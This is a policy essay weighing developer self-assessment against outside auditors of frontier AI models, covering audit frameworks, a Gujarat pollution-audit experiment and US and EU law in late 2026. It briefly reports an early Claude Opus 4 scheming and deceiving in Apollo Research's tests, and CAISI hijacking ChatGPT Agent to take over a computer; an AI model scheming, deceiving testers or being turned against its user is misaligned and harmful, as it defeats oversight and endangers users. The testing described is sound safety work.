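Developers know their own models best. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 in their daily research before its release, and concluded mainly from this experience that the model could not replace them. By contrast, METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days to run its tests, and did not try to verify whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds.

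A developer also sees how people use its models after release. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. An outside tester with a copy of the model would not have found these scientists.

Speed also favors assessment by the developer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. An outside body that had to learn about each model from scratch would struggle to keep up, and might deliver its verdicts after the next model was out. The developer can test snapshots of a model during training and fix problems as soon as it finds them.

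Self-assessment also makes it clear who is responsible. If a company trained a model, judged it safe and released it, nobody else can share the blame for a mistake. If outside experts had approved the model, the company could say it had relied on them, as Dayan said of AMAN's estimate. But clear responsibility has little value unless someone can discover the mistake, and the company controls much of the evidence needed to do so.

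### The case against it

The company that wants to sell a model also employs the people who judge whether it is too dangerous to release. The market is competitive, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises faster output and a lower price than before. A CB-2 verdict would probably bring costlier restrictions. Even honest assessors could be affected, because when a judgement is as unclear as the one on Mythos 5, a slight preference for the convenient answer may be enough to change the result.

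Repeated borderline decisions make this worse, because the company faces the same temptation with every model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model but warned that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. By November he was broadly satisfied with the decisions on biology, but not with the decision on AI research.

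Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than commercial interest, since good intentions do not remove them. Anthropic believes that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing new biological weapons. It built this belief into the definition of CB-2, chose tests to measure whether a model could replace such talent, and then ruled out CB-2 because the model lacked an expert's judgement. These steps support one another if the belief is right, but if the main barrier is something else, they could all be wrong in the same direction, and careful testing would not reveal the error.

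Outside partners helped design several of the tests, and independent experts graded the planning exercise. This reduces the danger of self-assessment but does not remove it, because Anthropic still decided which questions to ask and which weaknesses were disqualifying.

The developer's control over disclosure makes such errors harder for others to correct. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. Anthropic also has some reason to keep sensitive details of its research from competitors. But redactions can also hide weak evidence, and a reader cannot tell which kind of detail is missing.

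Developers' access, expertise and speed are good reasons for them to test their own models, probably before anyone else does, but much weaker reasons to leave the final judgement to them alone. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining independent evaluation with tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. Under such a system, outside reviewers could examine the redacted measures of research speed without Anthropic having to publish them.

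## Outside assessors of AI models

Outside experts already examine many of the leading AI models, usually at the developer's invitation. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors' usefulness will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they can see and publish, and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

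### The main kinds of assessor

The table shows how the arrangements usually work. Statutory auditors of AI models exist only in bills so far.

| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | Freedom to publish | Who must act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes before release | Whatever the contract allows | Nobody |
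| Government institute | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Sometimes deep, by voluntary agreement | Limited by the agreement | Nobody |
| Independent researcher | Nobody | A university, a charity or the researcher | Usually the public product | Free, at some risk of losing access | Nobody |
| Statutory auditor (proposed) | Depends on the bill | Not settled | Whatever the law requires | Reports to a regulator | A regulator, which could block the model |

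Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few had early or deeper access, generally under confidential contracts, and the developer had a large say in the timing and scope of the evaluation and in what was published. Some system cards did not even name the evaluators. METR is a partial exception among invited assessors. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see an unreleased model.

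The main government institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. No developer pays their staff, and some developers have shown them internal documents and the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. But a developer can stop cooperating, and a government that wants its own companies to win the AI race isn't a wholly neutral judge of them.

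Independent researchers choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish, but their access to models is limited. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that researchers who probe a model too hard can lose their accounts or face legal threats. For this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, favoured "safe harbors", which legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

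### What outsiders have changed

A clear recent case of an outside assessor opposing a developer's plans dates from May 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It trained the model further and released a later version, which it judged much better based on its own tests.

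That summer CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent and could take over the computer about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Brundage and colleagues write that the British and American institutes have also found problems that developers corrected before release.

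In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, so the company could not withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Before the release, METR and other reviewers criticised the experiments OpenAI had used to assess the worst harm someone might do with it. According to METR, OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including most of the urgent ones, and explained why it declined the rest.

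In the 2026 planning exercise on crop disease, Anthropic accepted Frontier Design's interpretation of the results but kept its own assessment of Mythos 5.1.

Outsiders seem to change a developer's safeguards and experiments more easily than its verdicts. It is hard to dispute a demonstration in which a stranger takes over a computer, but whether a model's advice amounts to rare expertise is a matter of judgement, and in all these cases the developer's judgement was final. The record is probably also biased in developers' favour, because most of it comes from the companies or from assessors they chose to work with. Confidential contracts may have hidden cases in which a developer ignored a contractor's advice.

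### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit. They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

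The auditor would also examine the whole company, including its computer security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. During Anthropic's eleven-month lapse, its filters were off only on the platforms contractors used, so somebody testing the public version of Claude would have found them working. An auditor with a list of every place the model ran, and the right to check each one, might have caught the problem.

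Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to rely on one:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage among the first examples.
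- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

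An AAL-1 auditor can find a bad argument in a risk report but may well miss a false record that the argument relies on. So for the next few years, even a good audit will depend on the developer being broadly honest.

AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can mislead readers within weeks. The paper proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Auditors would occasionally review a system in depth, monitor it automatically, and check it again after a serious incident or a new release. They would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. A supervisory body, modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

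The paper prefers private auditors under public supervision to government auditors. It argues that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that spreading the work limits the power of any one institution. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, so they have some interest in this conclusion. The paper also cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. This example weakens its case for private auditors, because there are far fewer frontier AI developers than listed companies and their auditors would have even fewer clients to choose from.

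The case for giving outside assessors deep access to AI models is stronger than the case for using private firms as the assessors. CAISI and its British counterpart, both government bodies, have produced some of the most useful findings so far.

### Who controls the test

An assessor can be honest, skilled and free of the developer's money and still depend on others for everything it needs to run a test. Adan and colleagues built a framework to describe this, called PAAI after its four headings:

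- Power is about who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, funding and models that the test needs.
- Access covers the terms on which the evaluator gets those resources, such as time limits and rules on publication.
- Adequacy is whether the resources and methods are good enough for the purpose, and whether the test suits the place where people will use the model.
- Independence is whether the evaluator can choose its targets, publish what it finds and continue with later models without anyone's approval.

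Adan and colleagues separate the two sides of power because different organisations often hold them. This gives four arrangements, each with an example from their data.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages |
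| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly, but with too little to expand | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office |

In 2025 Kenya's institute joined an international exercise to test AI agents. Its staff, who were credited as co-authors, wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, prepared test data in Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models, so its institute may not have been able to repeat the test alone.

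The study covers twelve African projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint exercises. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources had partial independence at most. This finding is partly true by definition, because the framework's definition of independence includes being able to continue without a supplier's approval. The sample is also small and comes from published documents.

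Adan and colleagues' framework is also useful outside Africa. METR chose its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic controlled the model and METR had access to it for ten business days. Under the framework, this looks like dependent innovation. A bigger budget would not have changed that, because METR could not have bought access to the unreleased model from anyone else.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

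Economists have tested whether it matters who hires the auditor, in a field experiment on factories rather than AI companies. Rules in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to have regular audits by outside firms, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system for two years.

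They divided 473 plants at random. The 240 in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, several things changed at once:

- The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
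- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, when the true readings were typically higher. In the control group, 29% of audits wrongly passed a plant on its particulate emissions, the soot and dust from its chimneys. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, which is good evidence that the arrangement mattered more than individual auditors' honesty.

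The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator. If the regulator had been unable to punish anyone, better reports might have changed little.

The experiment tested several changes together, so its results don't show precisely how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the central fund or the repeat visits. It also covered only one state and one kind of audit. Still, its evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most claims about auditors' incentives, because the plants in the two groups differed only by chance.

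Parts of the scheme would transfer to AI quite easily. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators from a list of qualified ones. Repeat checks might work even better than they did in Gujarat, because a saved version of a model stays the same, while smoke from a chimney varies from day to day. A second team could rerun a test on exactly what the first team examined.

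Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors to plants in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a sizeable auditing trade, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models and few outside groups can assess them. If there were three qualified evaluators, a developer would get the same one every few releases, and each evaluator would know that it might later want a job or a favour from the developer.

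Gujarat's auditors mostly had to report a number honestly and compare it with a legal limit. AI evaluators can report a test score honestly, but there is no agreed limit to compare it with, and somebody still has to judge what the score means. Paying evaluators from a central fund would make them less afraid to report bad news, but it would not help if they shared the developer's mistaken assumptions, as when America's separate agencies all held the same belief about Egypt in 1973.

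### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such a model as well as testing it itself. There are two exceptions:

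- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one.

The developer picks the evaluator. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release, and to include available external reports in what they send to the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the Act. The exception for similar models is reasonable, since repeating every test on a minor update would waste scarce experts' time. But it could matter a lot for a company that releases models every few weeks and judges each one largely by comparison with the last.

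California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not contain the safe harbour for outside testers that Bommasani and colleagues had favoured. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to influence policy well beyond the state.

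There is no equivalent federal law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that President Trump and the heads of the six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord lists four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

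The December deadlines make the accord more concrete, and Stan reports that the companies also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January 2027. A committee of directors can make managers respond, which most outside assessors can't do. But directors have a duty to shareholders, so it is odd to rely on them as the public's final protection.

Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

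| Bill | Who would test the models | What else it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding safety standards and make developers liable for some unintended harm to others | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
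| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with access. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, called the evaluators "an outside set of eyes". The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

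Evaluators who spend every day in a company's offices may come to think like its staff, or hope to join them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, and so would making them wait before taking a job at a company they had assessed. The bigger problem is that, as Hashim and colleagues point out, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the emergency power would begin almost at once. Anthropic released three models in ten weeks this autumn. At that pace it would release about 23 more before most of the bill took effect.

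The MONITOR Act would change what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. If a regulator can only block a model, the model goes on sale unless someone finds a good enough reason to stop it in time. If the developer needs approval, a slow or inconclusive evaluation delays the release instead. Requiring approval is safer, but it would put evaluators under heavy pressure to finish quickly, and it could give large companies with experienced legal teams an advantage over smaller ones. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, but his bill leaves the testing to outside organisations.

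Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national rules for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but without binding federal standards, its auditors may have little to measure a company against except the company's own promises.

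Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. They would have to report certain kinds of imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

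Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The word "imminent" does seem ill suited to a model that might help someone build a weapon over many months. But the duty to report to the government within three days is stronger than anything in the White House accord as published.

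The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Gujarat's experience suggests that this is not enough. A plant there did not need a contract that tied an auditor's pay to the results, because it could hire a different auditor the next time.

If an evaluator's yearly contract has a 90% chance of renewal each time, the evaluator can expect an average of nine more years of fees. If one damaging report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, that average falls to five years. The evaluator therefore loses four years' expected income by reporting honestly, even though its fee for that report is unchanged. A rule that kept developers from choosing their own evaluators would remove most of this loss, even if the developers still paid them.
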